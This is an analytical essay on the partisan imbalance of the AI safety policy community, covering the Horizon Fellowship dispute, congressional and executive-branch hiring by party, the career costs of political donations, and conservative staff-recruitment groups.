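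The parties also cite different research on the same subject. Furnas and colleagues compared two think tank papers on the minimum wage, one by the left-of-centre Urban Institute and one by the right-of-centre Employment Policies Institute. The Urban Institute paper mostly cited research on who gains and loses income, while the Employment Policies Institute paper mostly cited research on jobs. Only one of the 62 studies they cited appeared in both papers.

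It isn't clear how much of this comes from scientists' own politics. The paper suggests that scientists, most of whom are Democrats, may choose subjects that interest Democrats and so give them more to cite. If so, people who use the research are seeing the effect of scientists avoiding unwelcome topics, as Duarte and colleagues described. But Republicans may also have less use for research that supports new government programmes, whoever produces it.

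Political balance within a profession evidently does not guarantee that both parties will use its work. According to Duarte and colleagues, surveys from the 2000s found about as many conservative as liberal academics in computer science. Yet Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that policy documents from both sides cited the same computer science papers at only 20–25% of the rate expected if party made no difference. Economics papers reached about half the expected rate. The surveys of computer scientists are old, and the academics who write for policymakers may differ from the rest of their field.

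Papers that both sides cite tend to be older and more prominent in their own field, and fewer are preprints. This puts AI safety research at a disadvantage, since much of it is recent and circulates as preprints. Think tank documents that cited papers used by both sides later received 36.9% more citations in other policy documents, after adjusting for topic and other factors. The difference was 65% for right-of-centre think tanks and 25.6% for left-of-centre ones. Furnas and Wang don't claim that the shared citations caused this, since better think tank documents may both cite better research and attract more attention. But a group that wants Republicans to read its work could reasonably start with evidence Republicans already use.

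### Where uniformity should matter most

Uniformity is most likely to matter for questions that depend on values. In the Wikipedia study, the association between mixed teams and quality was far stronger for political articles than for scientific ones. Furnas made a similar point to Northwestern University's news service, saying that the parties use some of the same economists' work on tax policy but have little research in common on race, gender or climate.

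AI policy involves both factual and political questions. Whether a model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen is largely a matter of fact, but people's views on whether a company should need the government's permission to release it depend on how much they trust companies and the state. Advisers who have only ever discussed licensing with people who trust regulators may present the need for it as a technical conclusion.

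Slow or missing feedback should also make shared errors last longer, though this is an inference from how the mechanisms work and none of these studies tested it. A forecast that AI systems will pass a certain benchmark within a year can soon be checked, but an estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century may never get a clear test. People who make such estimates mostly compare them with each other's, so if all the estimates start too high or too low, their agreement will look like confirmation.

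Outside review can make up for a politically uniform staff. Members of the other party, industry lobbyists and lawyers have reason to look for faults in a published bill, but a private memo, a grant decision or a training syllabus may have no such readers. Dean Ball argued that the material on bias and equity in NIST's AI risk framework gave Republicans some reason to see AI safety as a progressive cause. A conservative on the drafting team might have warned of that reaction, although the agency could have kept the text anyway.

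Political uniformity should matter least for technical work that other people can repeat. A team of Democrats measuring how well a model writes malicious code should get about the same numbers as a team of Republicans. The choice of what to measure leaves more room for politics. A group worried about losing control of AI and a group worried about political censorship would design different tests, even if both reported their results accurately.

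### From academics to policy staff

No study appears to have compared politically mixed and politically uniform teams doing AI policy work. The academic results apply only partly, because a researcher usually chooses the question and publishes under their own name, while a congressional aide works for an elected member who sets the aims. A left-leaning aide in a Republican office has conservative colleagues who will read their drafts. Sending people from a politically uniform community into offices of both parties can therefore create mixed teams, if the Republican offices accept them.

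The argument that political balance improves the quality of work is stronger for the organisations that decide what the field works on. Funders choose which problems get money, think tanks choose which proposals to develop, and training programmes choose what newcomers read. Colleagues at such an organisation may share both politics and professional contacts, and can go years without hearing from an informed opponent.

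Researchers could test for these effects directly by giving AI policy staff versions of an evaluation report that differ only in their conclusions, as in the peer review experiments, and asking them to rate its methods. They could also ask politically mixed and politically uniform teams to write advice on the same bill and have reviewers grade it blind. Recruiting enough working experts is possible in principle. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, recruited 2,425 economists from 19 countries for a randomised experiment on ideological bias. AI policy is a much smaller profession, so a study of it could probably detect only large effects.

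### Is party the right thing to balance?

Party may be the wrong measure if the aim is better work. In a handbook chapter on political bias in the social sciences, Jussim (2023) guessed that scrutiny of politicised topics starts to fail when people on the left outnumber those on the right by about 3 to 1. Jussim acknowledged that no data support the figure and that the threshold may vary between fields. The ratio is roughly 16 or 17 to 1 among both effective altruists and alignment researchers, far above that threshold.

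However, the imbalance is smaller if centrists and libertarians can also supply the missing disagreement. Duarte and colleagues wanted more non-liberals of every kind, including libertarians and moderates. In the 2024 EA Survey, left-leaning respondents outnumbered right-leaning, centrist and libertarian respondents combined by about 3 to 1. Among AE Studio's alignment researchers, progressives outnumbered everyone else by only about 1.2 to 1, although some of the others chose labels that are hard to place. A libertarian can challenge a licensing proposal as sharply as a conservative can, but may have little to say about religion, family or the nation, which matter to many Republicans.

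Other differences may affect the work more than party does. In the immigration study, views on immigration seemed to matter only after the analysis accounted for discipline. Sociologists and economists learn different methods. Similarly, a team of only machine-learning researchers could miss problems that a lawyer or an intelligence officer would see. Class and education may also matter. Many effective altruists went to highly ranked universities, and a conservative from the same universities would share many of their assumptions about how institutions work.

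The AI safety community is most likely to leave unchallenged the belief that advanced AI could soon cause a catastrophe. People join because they hold this belief, and the community's funders pay for work that assumes it. Duarte and colleagues warned that a field can become a moral community whose members stop seeing certain hypotheses. The AI safety community shares a commitment to reducing AI risk more than it shares left-wing politics. By this argument, the most useful dissenters are well-informed people who think the risk is small or distant, whichever party they support.

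Party still matters in ways these alternatives do not cover. It roughly predicts people's views on federal power, regulation and national security, which shape any AI law. Many offices in Washington also use it to decide whom to hire and whom to believe, and a sceptical Democrat does not help a group get a meeting with a Republican committee chairman. The evidence on trust is therefore a better reason to recruit Republicans than the evidence on quality. A Republican who went through the same fellowships and shares the community's forecasts would improve its access to Republican offices, but would do little to correct those forecasts if they are wrong.

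## The Horizon Fellowship and the dispute over funded staff in Congress

The Horizon Fellowship pays people who know about AI, biotechnology and similar fields to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and Washington think tanks for up to two years. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit that runs it, started with money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Critics see the fellowship as a way for one movement to put its people into government. It is also one of the few sources of AI policy staff for which anyone has published placements by party.

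### How the fellowship works

Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, got the idea for the Horizon Fellowship in 2019 while hiring for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Many applicants knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, and hiring them was risky, he said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to incubate the fellowship, which was meant for such people, and paid almost $3 million for the first class in 2022. Horizon then became a separate nonprofit and spent $2.66 million in its first year.

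Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the terms for the 2027 cohort. Applicants don't need policy experience. They answer written questions, have interviews and reference checks, and do a short paid work test. Horizon planned to make most of its offers by the end of November 2026. From January to March, fellows train part-time and online, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. They then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field.

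Matching takes place in April and May. Fellows decide which offices to approach, Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare for interviews, and the offices choose whom to take. Horizon says most fellows get several offers and nearly all find a place. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' experience and no PhD, can go only to think tanks.

During a placement, Horizon pays the fellow and the host directs the work, so a congressional office gets a full-time specialist without spending any of its own salary budget. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows this, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). The base salary is $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. Junior placements last six months and the others a year, and fellows can sometimes renew for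 a second term.

By 2026 the programme had more than 100 fellows and alumni. Horizon says that over 90% of alumni went on to full-time jobs in policy and government. That figure does not separate government jobs from think tank jobs, so it doesn't show how many fellows became permanent public servants. Horizon's 2027 call lists past placements at the Commerce and State departments, the Senate Commerce Committee, the House select committee on China and the Carnegie Endowment, among others. Past placements are only a rough guide to where fellows work now.

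### The dispute of 2023

Politico's report came out in October 2023, while the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was preparing AI legislation with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who had just proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current or former fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and three federal departments.

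Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. He thought congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Some critics expected licensing to protect both companies from smaller competitors.

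The financial version of this charge is weak. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant and received no shares in return, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had also publicly opposed licensing that June. But Stretton's rule covers policy interests as well as financial ones, and Open Philanthropy openly wanted the government to act on catastrophic risk.

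David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected to the lack of disclosure. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a foundation that looked independent. A congressional office may know that Horizon pays its fellow's salary but not know where Horizon gets its money.

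Other critics thought the fellows and the groups around them had too narrow a range of views. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, called the people in Open Philanthropy's network "so homogenous in their ideology". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, feared that talk of extinction would use up the little attention Congress gives to technology. Both wanted lawmakers to address harms from existing systems, such as biased decisions. Their complaint had little to do with party. In 2023 the loudest objections to Horizon came from people who wanted more attention to discrimination, the subject that later put many Republicans off AI safety.

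Zwetsloot replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it neither screened applicants for belief in long-term AI risks nor directed fellows to particular offices. A month later he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon turned down donors who wanted to use the fellowship to influence specific policies. Several host offices played down their fellows' role. Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy, and an aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act.

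The claim about screening is hard to accept in full for the first cohort. According to a document Politico found, which Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022, the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. The fellowship also welcomed "ideological diversity," according to the document, and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. Candidates could be interested in a risk without believing it was large, but people who think AI catastrophe is science fiction probably would not have applied. Horizon's web page about the fellowship no longer contained this wording by the time Politico wrote about it.

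A programme can also end up with a narrow group without screening applicants for their beliefs. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, now works on AI policy at the free-market Abundance Institute. In a May 2026 interview in *Launchpad*, a newsletter from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, he said that moving into policy used to be hard and expensive for engineers, so those who were optimistic or neutral about technology stayed in industry while the pessimists went into policy. He was talking about engineers in general and thought that Horizon helped with some of the resulting problems. But if he is right, a fellowship that takes the best applicants without asking what they believe will still get a disproportionate number of pessimists.

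Horizon finds applicants both inside and outside the AI safety community. Effective altruism's opportunities board listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks", and the LessWrong forum carried a recruiting post called *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*. State universities such as Binghamton and Rutgers also advertised the programme to their students. Horizon does not appear to have published how many fellows come from each source.

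### Who pays for Horizon now

Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, and the share is still hard to work out. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. But Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, based on tax filings, puts Horizon's total revenue that year at $4.35 million. Both figures could be right if the grant covered several years or fell in a different accounting year.

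Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, another database of tax filings, lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable for 2024. Both manage donor-advised funds, which let people set money aside for charity and recommend grants later. The public filing names the fund but not the donor. Horizon says its donors span the ideological spectrum, and the Chronicle's short list of early supporters included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, but outsiders can't check how much of the money comes from any one side. Of the objections raised in 2023, the one about disclosure is now the strongest. It would also be the easiest to answer, since Horizon could publish each large donor's share of its budget.

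### Nine Republican offices and six Democratic ones

Horizon's ties to effective altruism had not seemed partisan in 2023, but they began to as AI safety came to look like a Democratic cause. The fellowship's placements in Congress should show whether it mainly supplied staff to Democrats.

Horizon's congressional placements lean slightly Republican. The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, found that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The count dates from the later part of 2025, because the article describes a chip export bill from that August as already part of the Senate's defence bill. No later count by party seems to be public.

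Fifteen placements are too few to show that Horizon favours Republicans. If every placement were equally likely to go to either party, a split at least this uneven would occur about 60% of the time. The figures do rule out a programme that sends nearly everyone to Democrats, but they omit most of Horizon's fellows, since many went to agencies and think tanks.

The Examiner expressed more concern about fellows' work in the offices that host them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, had hosted a Horizon fellow before he introduced the August bill, the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. While the fellow was there, Banks's office wrote letters with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Many effective altruists support limits on chip exports. Banks's office did not say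 whether the fellow had worked on the bill.

This doesn't show that the fellow changed anything, because Republicans who worry about China had their own reasons to restrict chip sales. An office that already wanted a chip bill might well ask for a fellow who could help write one. The fellow may still have affected the details or how soon the bill was ready, but either would be hard for an outsider to see. Horizon's profiles of its fellows are somewhat better evidence. One describes a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee as "supporting export controls", and another describes a fellow at the Commerce Department's export control bureau who studied how the controls could reduce risks from AI and biology. Both received offers to stay in government. So fellows do work on policies that effective altruists care about, for hosts who had chosen to work on them.

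### Balanced hosts and balanced fellows

A count of host offices shows who accepted fellows but almost nothing about the fellows' own politics. An office with a small budget has good reason to accept a free specialist, so nine Republican offices could have taken only Democrats.

The Examiner's count would be the same whatever the fellows' own politics, and the political balance among the fellows could differ greatly from the balance among the offices. If Horizon's 15 congressional fellows leaned right at the same rate as respondents to the 2024 EA Survey (4.5%), on average fewer than one of them would have been right-leaning, and at least eight of the nine Republican offices would usually have had a fellow who was not. Horizon also recruits outside the EA community, so the real number of right-leaning fellows is probably higher.

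Horizon says that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum". A person close to the institute told the Examiner that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. The essays show that fellows' views on AI risk vary, but not how anyone votes. Horizon could resolve most of the uncertainty by anonymously asking each new cohort about their party and, separately, how likely they think an AI catastrophe is.

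Whether balance matters more among the host offices or among the fellows depends on the purpose. For getting technical advice to both parties, balance among the hosts matters more, because a Republican senator's staff can learn how AI models work from a left-leaning engineer. Balance among the fellows matters more for their later careers. An office may accept free help from someone it would never hire, so a programme with evenly split hosts could still produce alumni who find permanent jobs mostly with one party. If the aim is to include people who disagree with each other, only the fellows' own views matter, including their views on AI risk.

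### TechCongress as a comparison

When critics questioned Horizon in 2023, both Zwetsloot and Open Philanthropy pointed out that other groups fund staff in Congress. The American Political Science Association has placed fellows on congressional staffs since 1953. The closest comparison to Horizon is TechCongress, which is several years older and did not begin as an Open Philanthropy project. Travis Moore founded it after six years as an aide to a House Democrat. He modelled it on a programme that brings health professionals to Capitol Hill, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), and it has placed 140 technologists in about a decade.

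TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* names the host of each of its 15 fellows for 2026. Sorted by party, the hosts are:

| Side | Fellows | Host offices |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 8 | Senators Wyden, Schatz and Warner; Representatives Matsui, Ocasio-Cortez and Trahan; minority staff of the House Oversight and Judiciary committees |
| Republican | 6 | Senators Rounds and Schmitt; Representatives Fedorchak and Van Epps; majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House select committee on China |
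| Not stated | 1 | House Appropriations Committee |

Roll Call reports a class of 16, so the list may be missing one placement. The comparison with Horizon is also a little uneven, because TechCongress's figures cover one year and the Examiner's seem to cover every placement since Horizon began.

Even so, both programmes have ended up with host offices split fairly evenly between the parties, although TechCongress has a founder from Democratic politics and Horizon started with effective altruist money. The most likely reason is that offices in both parties lack technical staff and will accept good ones for free. If so, Horizon's nine-to-six split is fair evidence that Republican offices want such staff, but poor evidence that Horizon itself is politically balanced. The programmes are not wholly separate, however. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, another profile drawn from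 financial records, lists about $240,000 in grants from Horizon to TechCongress.

The TechCongress list also shows that the subjects fellows work on differ by party. Five of the eight fellows with Democratic hosts work on data privacy, but none of the six with Republican hosts do. Four of those six work on subjects related to defence, China or the chip industry, such as export controls, military uses of AI and the Space Force. A fellow who wants to work on AI and national security will therefore find more openings with Republicans, whatever the fellow's own politics. This difference may have helped Horizon, whose funder cared more about biological weapons and chips than about consumer protection.

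TechCongress doesn't publish its fellows' politics either, but Roll Call describes one fellow, Lars Erik Schonander, who went from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, to the Senate Small Business Committee under the Republican Joni Ernst. He already knew congressional staff from briefing them, which suggests conservative institutes are a sensible place to look for fellows whom Republican offices would later hire.

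### What Horizon has changed since 2025

Horizon now works with some of those institutes. The 2027 call lists the Foundation for American Innovation as a host, and the Examiner reports that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has recruited Horizon fellows. In August 2026 Horizon and the Foundation for American Innovation were due to hold a three-day workshop in Washington for people considering careers in AI policy. Chilson was due to speak there, and his interview for Horizon's newsletter covered why conservatives and free-market technologists should enter the field.

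Horizon has also built programmes around the Trump administration's priorities. In mid-2026, after the president signed an executive order and a national security memorandum on AI, Horizon announced the AI Rapid Response Fellowship in *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*. The fellowship sends experienced people to executive branch offices as soon as possible, without months of training first. Horizon describes another programme in *The “AI for Science” opportunity*. It sends AI specialists to the national laboratories to work on the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's main project for using AI in science.

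These programmes make it harder to call Horizon an arm of the Democratic Party, because a Republican administration would be supervising the fellows. The number of people they have placed is not public. The 2026 recruiting material mentions past placements at the Department of War, but that is the new name for the Defense Department, where Horizon already had fellows in 2023. Those placements may therefore have been made before Trump returned to office.

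Other changes have made the main fellowship attractive to more kinds of people. The standard salary has risen from $105,000 in 2023 to $130,000, and the new senior level is for people with 12 or more years of experience. A separate Career Accelerator offers part-time mentoring and up to $100,000 in career funding. Better pay should make it easier for someone with a mortgage and no attachment to the cause to take the job, but it doesn't specifically favour conservatives. The partnerships with right-leaning institutes are a more direct way to recruit them, since they can reach people who have never visited an effective altruist website.

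Horizon did all this work on its Republican connections while Republicans controlled both Congress and the White House, when any programme that wanted influential placements had a reason to seek Republicans out. The work has not stopped attacks on effective altruism, such as The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. The 2027 cohort will be a better test of those connections. Its fellows will look for hosts in April and May, when Democrats will run every committee and Republican committee staffs will be much smaller than before. Those staffs will have more use for free help, but fellows who want to work on bills that can pass will have more reason to choose Democrats.

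## How party affects hiring in Congress and the executive branch

Congressional offices usually fill permanent jobs with people from their own party. An office risks little by taking on a fellow whose politics it doesn't share, at no cost to the office, because the fellow leaves after a year or two. In the executive branch, party matters a great deal for political appointments but, at least until 2019, mattered very little for civil service jobs.

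### How staff build a career in one party

A career in Congress often begins with an internship, usually followed by a junior job in a member's personal office, answering phones and constituents' letters. Staff then become legislative assistants, who cover a few subjects and advise the member on votes. Experienced staff go on to run a member's office or join a committee, where they specialise in one area and draft bills. People also enter through campaign work, because a newly elected member has a whole office to fill and already knows the campaign staff.

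Referrals matter at every step. An office with many applications will look first at people recommended by someone it trusts, usually a member of the same party. American Moment, a conservative group that places interns in Washington, describes the first job as "the steepest hill to climb", because some institution has to be the first to put its reputation behind a newcomer. Working for that first employer also associates the newcomer with a party.

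Few people change sides afterwards. Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, call moves across party lines "extremely rare". Long hours, falling pay and poor job security put off people without strong partisan views, and members look for loyalty as well as expertise. The campaigns, interest groups and lobbying firms where staff hope to work next also tend to hire people with a record in one party. A Republican aide who spends two years with a Democrat may therefore find it harder to get those jobs. But most of the staff in the study worked for only one member, so many never had an occasion to change sides.

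Montgomery and Nyhan studied whether staff change what members do. They used House employment records to find pairs of members who had employed the same senior or policy aide in different Congresses, then tested whether those members were more alike than their other characteristics would predict. Members who had shared senior aides, such as chiefs of staff, were more similar in how effectively they moved bills. Members who had shared aides also voted more alike, but only when the analysis included policy staff as well as senior staff. Montgomery and Nyhan can't fully rule out another explanation, that members hire aides from colleagues they already resemble.

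If the effect is real, an AI specialist who moves from one Democratic office to another spreads knowledge and policy positions among Democrats, but hardly anyone takes them to Republican offices. Paul Ryan's chief of staff as Speaker had run the offices of three other Republicans, and Barack Obama hired his Senate chief of staff from the former Democratic leader Tom Daschle. The field needs people with careers in each party if its ideas are to circulate in both.

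Fellowships let technical people enter government without first interning or working on a campaign. Fellows start at a higher level than most newcomers, but they lack the party record that a permanent employer may look for.

### How an administration fills its political posts

A president has about 4,000 political posts to fill, according to *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, a post on the LessWrong forum. About 1,300 need Senate confirmation, and about 500, mostly in the White House, do not. The rest are about 750 senior management jobs and 1,500 lower-level policy jobs known as Schedule C. Very few of these posts involve AI risk.

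The White House's Presidential Personnel Office vets the candidates by looking at their party registration, public statements and political donations. Donations probably count most, according to the post. Donations are easy to check, because anyone can search federal records by name, while the office may never find an old social media post. For the most closely examined jobs, a spouse's donations can matter too.

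Presidents of both parties tend to fill political posts with members of their own party. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) matched personnel records of nearly all federal employees from 1997 to 2019 to voter registrations, identifying the party affiliation of almost two million people. Political appointees were 49 percentage points more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president than under a Republican one, and 46 points more likely to be Republicans under a Republican president than under a Democratic one. Among civil servants, the share of Democrats stayed nearly constant whoever was president, and political alignment had no visible effect on promotion.

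Those records end before Trump's second term. The LessWrong post describes a new class of about 50,000 jobs, called Schedule Policy/Career, which lack the traditional protections against partisan screening. Some people speculate that officials now also check donations when hiring for ordinary civil service jobs, which would be illegal. The post expresses doubt that this happens systematically, and a contact in the government reported that donations have mostly not affected hiring for technical jobs below the leadership level.

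### Is a small donation worth the cost?

DanielFilan (2025) reported in *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* that several people in AI governance had told him of job candidates who ruled themselves out of policy jobs by donating less than $10. A $3 donation does almost nothing for a campaign but stays on the public record, and the donor may not yet know that they will want a government job.

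The later post includes a more specific story, in which a $25 donation to Hillary Clinton years earlier kept someone from getting a fairly important political appointment. Its author had heard many similar stories about political appointments but none about the civil service. The post estimates that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats made it about 20% harder to get a civil service job at the time.

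These claims are hearsay. DanielFilan described his evidence as "thing people have told me that seems right", and the other author, a technical person, had spoken to about seven people in policy. Rejected candidates often don't learn the real reason, and blaming a donation is less painful than blaming a weak interview. But the stories fit what is known about appointments, and a personnel office with thousands of names to check has good reason to use a quick test.

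The longer post includes a quiz for people wondering whether to keep their record clean for a Republican administration. The post calls the scoring "kind of silly", but it shows how these informants rank the obstacles. Someone who gave Clinton $25 in 2016 loses three points, one for ever having donated to a Democrat and two because the donation went to a presidential candidate. Someone publicly tied to EA who has worked for a closely affiliated organisation known for predicting doom also loses three. People lose half a point for woke or anti-Trump statements that take some digging to find, and a full point more if the statements are in a newspaper.

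The author also thinks that public ties to EA or AI safety may be a bigger barrier to being hired than party, and that this was already true under Biden. The attacks on EA by Trump officials in September 2026 must have raised that barrier. A conservative from the AI safety community may therefore fail the loyalty check despite being a registered Republican.

One reader of DanielFilan's post objected that people worried about AI should be more involved in politics, and asked what the field would lose if everyone stayed out so that a couple of people could get government jobs. Others defended the post's advice. One of them estimated that 200,000 effective altruists giving $50 each would give $1 million in total, but the correct figure is $10 million. The total would be $1 million with 20,000 people, which that reader considered more realistic. Even the larger sum might not change any single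 race if it were spread over many candidates.

The disagreement depends mostly on how many people the government will ever want. According to the longer post, the government may at some point need between one and five very senior AI safety people, and it is hard to imagine it needing more than 40 while it is still being selective. If that is right, it makes little sense for thousands of researchers to stop donating. The post's advice is therefore aimed at people who are seriously considering policy work and would serve under a Republican. It advises them to normally give nothing, or to give only to Republicans if they would otherwise donate at least $10,000 over two years and don't want a political post under a Democrat.

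The person who copied *Considerations around career costs of political donations* to the EA Forum thought the good done by large donations strongly outweighs the harm to the donor's career for almost everyone, and suggested that people thinking of giving Democrats less than $1,000 either give nothing or give more than $1,000. A commenter, tlevin, pointed out that another donation does little further harm to the career of someone who has already given to the same party or has publicly criticized the other one for years.

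People agree about small gifts more than the argument suggests. Giving $25 isn't worth it for someone who might want a political appointment, since the candidate will hardly notice it. Large gifts are a harder choice because they can help elect a supporter of AI safety laws. According to the longer post, giving to both parties doesn't solve the problem because personnel officials don't treat it as neutrality. Donations to advocacy groups can stay private, but by the post's estimate they usually help a candidate less than a fifth as much as direct gifts.

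Anthropic employees' largest candidate donations have gone to Democrats, and people who want to support the legislators who wrote state AI safety laws will often give to Democrats too. These donations make the donors harder to place in a Republican administration, whatever their own politics, so political giving mainly reduces the number of people from the field who can work in Republican administrations.

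### Do officials work less well for a president they oppose?

Administrations have a practical reason to want like-minded staff. Spenkuch and colleagues tested it by studying more than 15,000 procurement officers, who oversee government contracts and whose results are easier to measure than those of most officials. They compared each officer's contracts under presidents of the officer's own party with those under other presidents.

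When officers and presidents were from different parties, cost overruns rose by about 1% of a contract's initial value. That is about 6% more than the average overrun, which implies an average of around 17% of initial value. The effect was concentrated in large, uncertain contracts, where an officer's effort matters most, and complex contracts also ran late more often. The increase in overruns appeared around both the change from Bush to Obama and the change from Obama to Trump. An earlier working paper of the same title (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2021) put the increase in overruns at 8%.

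Officers did not get noticeably different work when the presidency changed parties, so morale is the likely explanation. In government surveys, federal employees reported more effort and a stronger sense of their agency's mission when their own party held the White House.

This is good evidence of a small but real harm, but it comes from contract management, and nobody has measured the same thing among people who test AI models or write AI rules. If it applies to them, an agency that rejected a much better engineer because of party would probably still lose more than it gained. Republican presidents would be affected more, because the working paper found that Democrats were the largest group in the civil service and were even more overrepresented in senior positions.

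### How the right recruits, and its Democratic counterparts

American Moment, founded in 2021, tries to help young conservatives get their first jobs in government. Its fellows earn $3,250 a month for three months. They work four days a week as interns in Congress or the executive branch and spend Fridays in seminars with officials and policy experts. They don't need a degree or political experience.

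American Moment chose ten fellows from more than 200 applicants for its first class, according to its *Inaugural Fellowship for American Statecraft Class Begins*. Their hosts included the Senate offices of Marco Rubio and Josh Hawley and several conservative institutes. The programme now takes 15 to 30 paid fellows a semester, according to Semafor figures repeated in IBTimes UK's *MAGA Group With Reported $12M Backing Invokes 'Cold Civil War'* (2026). *How a MAGA youth movement is training ‘10,000 Stephen Millers’* (Smith, 2026) describes the group as filling the administration with the new right.

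The 10,000 in Smith's title is a goal of the group's chief executive, Nick Solheim, and refers to the White House chief of staff. At three classes a year, the paid fellowship would take more than a century to produce that many graduates. Solheim says the group has trained several thousand people, so most of them must have come through lighter programmes, such as a 12-week Friday seminar series for people who already have internships or junior jobs.

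American Moment openly selects applicants for their political beliefs. Semafor, as quoted in Truthdig's *Spreading Stephen Miller Like Measles*, reported that applicants should oppose immigration, free trade and foreign military ventures. The Horizon Fellowship pays its standard fellows more than three times as much per month as American Moment does, recruits specialists and says it doesn't select for policy views. A Republican office can therefore be fairly sure of an American Moment graduate's politics, but would have to ask a Horizon fellow about theirs.

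The David Network recruits mainly from the Ivy League, MIT, Stanford, the University of Chicago and the University of Texas at Austin, according to The Nation's *The Conservative Organization Building a New Young Elite*. It grew out of a gathering of anti-abortion students. It claims to include more than 5,000 students, alumni and professionals and to have placed over 200 members in jobs. Only 28 of the 171 employers in its network are in government, compared with 43 in technology and 32 in finance. The network checks students' ideology before introducing them to employers or officials.

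This group is probably the most useful of these for AI policy, because it reaches conservative students at some of the universities where AI safety groups look for talent. Its events in 2026 included a hackathon and a talk on AI with Republican congressman Rich McCormick. But it is small, with revenue of almost $1.5 million in fiscal year 2025. Its members can also earn far more in technology or finance than in a congressional office.

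American Ascent, which launched on 9 November 2026, six days after the midterms, aims to find candidates for office. Politico reported that its chairman, the Republican donor Thomas Klingenstein, had pledged $12 million, but did not confirm that he had paid it in full, according to IBTimes UK's *New 'Cold Civil War' Group American Ascent Funded With $12M* (2026). The group is preparing for the 2028 elections and lists American Moment as a partner, so it may eventually help elect politicians whose offices American Moment's graduates could staff. Klingenstein has called reaching across the aisle "a sucker's game", according to The Daily Beast's *Don Jr. and JD Vance Allies Launch Power Grab After GOP Disaster* (2026). Members of Congress who agree with him will be unlikely to cooperate on a cross-party AI bill.

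In September 2026 Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, began a tour of college campuses and conservative media to recruit federal workers. His agency oversees the civil service, while a separate White House office vets appointees. Talking Points Memo's *Trump Official Teams Up With Right-Wing Influencers* (2026) lists stops at the University of Florida, Texas A&M, the University of Austin, Stanford and Arizona State. On Charlie Kirk's former show, Kupor said only 7% of federal workers were under 30, called for "patriotic people" to apply and promoted a 29 October event with on-the-spot job offers.

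A shortage of young staff is a good reason to visit campuses, and Stanford is not a conservative campus. The choice of broadcasters could still affect who applies, even if the officials who make the offers ignore party. One host, Benny Johnson, invited everyone who wanted a government "small enough to drown in a bathtub" to apply.

Democrats have their own organisations. Run for Something, founded in 2017, recruits young progressives to run for state and local office and is a rough counterpart to American Ascent. Arena trains staff for Democratic campaigns. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation is officially nonpartisan, but it pays interns to work for members of a caucus that is almost entirely Democratic, so many of these interns get their first job with Democrats.

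Press coverage is a poor guide to which party has the larger recruiting system. Much of the detailed reporting on the conservative groups comes from left-leaning outlets, which have less reason to investigate recruiters on their own side. Figures on presidential appointees are better evidence, and they show that both parties favour their own people almost equally.

### A worked example

Suppose 200 people apply for policy jobs in Congress, and their politics match those of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey. About 140 lean left, 9 lean right, 24 are in the centre, 15 are libertarian and 12 choose another label. Ten Democratic and ten Republican offices each want to hire one person. Democratic offices accept only left-leaning applicants, Republican offices accept only right-leaning ones, and every applicant would take any job offered.

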